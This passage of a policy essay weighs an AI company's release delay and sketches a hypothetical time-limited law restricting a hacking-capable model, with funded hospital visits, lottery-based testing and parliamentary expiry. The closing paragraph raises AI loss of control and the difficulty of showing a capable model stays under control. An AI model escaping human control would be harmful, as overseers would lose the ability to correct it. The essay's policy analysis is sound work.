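Mathur reports that during its six-week delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, built more secure computing clusters, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. But outsiders can't judge how much those fixes achieved without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough.

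A government could write a restriction that is easier to judge. Suppose a new AI model can break into an ordinary hospital's network without expert help. An invented country bars the general release of any such model for nine months, but lets vetted defenders use it. The law also covers 1,000 hospitals and water companies:

| Part of the law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Named tasks | Each organisation disconnects machines that do not need the internet, installs urgent patches and proves that it can restore its backups |
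| Owner | The head of the national cyber agency, who controls the money and sends technicians |
| Money | 40 million for 1,000 visits, plus 4 million a year for five years of upkeep and new tests |
| Published counts | Every month, the number of visits and the share of organisations that pass a surprise test by an outside firm |
| Expiry date | Nine months, or earlier if anyone can download a comparable model; an extension needs a new vote in parliament |

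A lottery decides which organisations get the first visits. Halfway through, technicians have visited 500, and the outside firm tests 100 chosen at random from each half. Of the 100 visited organisations tested, 70 pass, compared with 20 of the 100 still waiting. The visits therefore seem to have protected about 50 of every 100 organisations visited, or 250 of the 500, that would otherwise have failed.

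If the second half goes equally well, 700 organisations will pass by the end, compared with about 200 without the programme. The extra 500 would be a productive use of the nine months. The visits could have gone ahead without the restriction, but attackers would have had the model while most organisations were still waiting for a visit. If a comparable model became downloadable halfway through, only the first 250 of the extra 500 would count. The full budget is 60 million, or 120,000 for each of the 500, excluding what ordinary users lost by waiting for the model.

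The monthly counts could also show failure early. If only 25 of the 100 visited organisations had passed, the difference from 20 could easily be due to chance. Parliament would then know, with more than four months left, that it was paying for visits that achieved little, and it could change the tasks or end the restriction.

The law would still restrict companies that had attacked nobody, and would apply before any attack, so it has two of the three features that Kapoor and Narayanan consider extraordinary. It avoids the third because parliament passes it and must vote again to extend it. Officials could still choose easy tasks, or technicians could prepare organisations for the test instead of a real attack, so the outside firm would need to vary its methods.

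A similar law for loss of control over AI could name who is responsible, provide money and set an expiry date. It could also require companies to report incidents within days and publish how much access evaluators had. The surprise test would be the hard part, because nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a much more capable model will stay under control.
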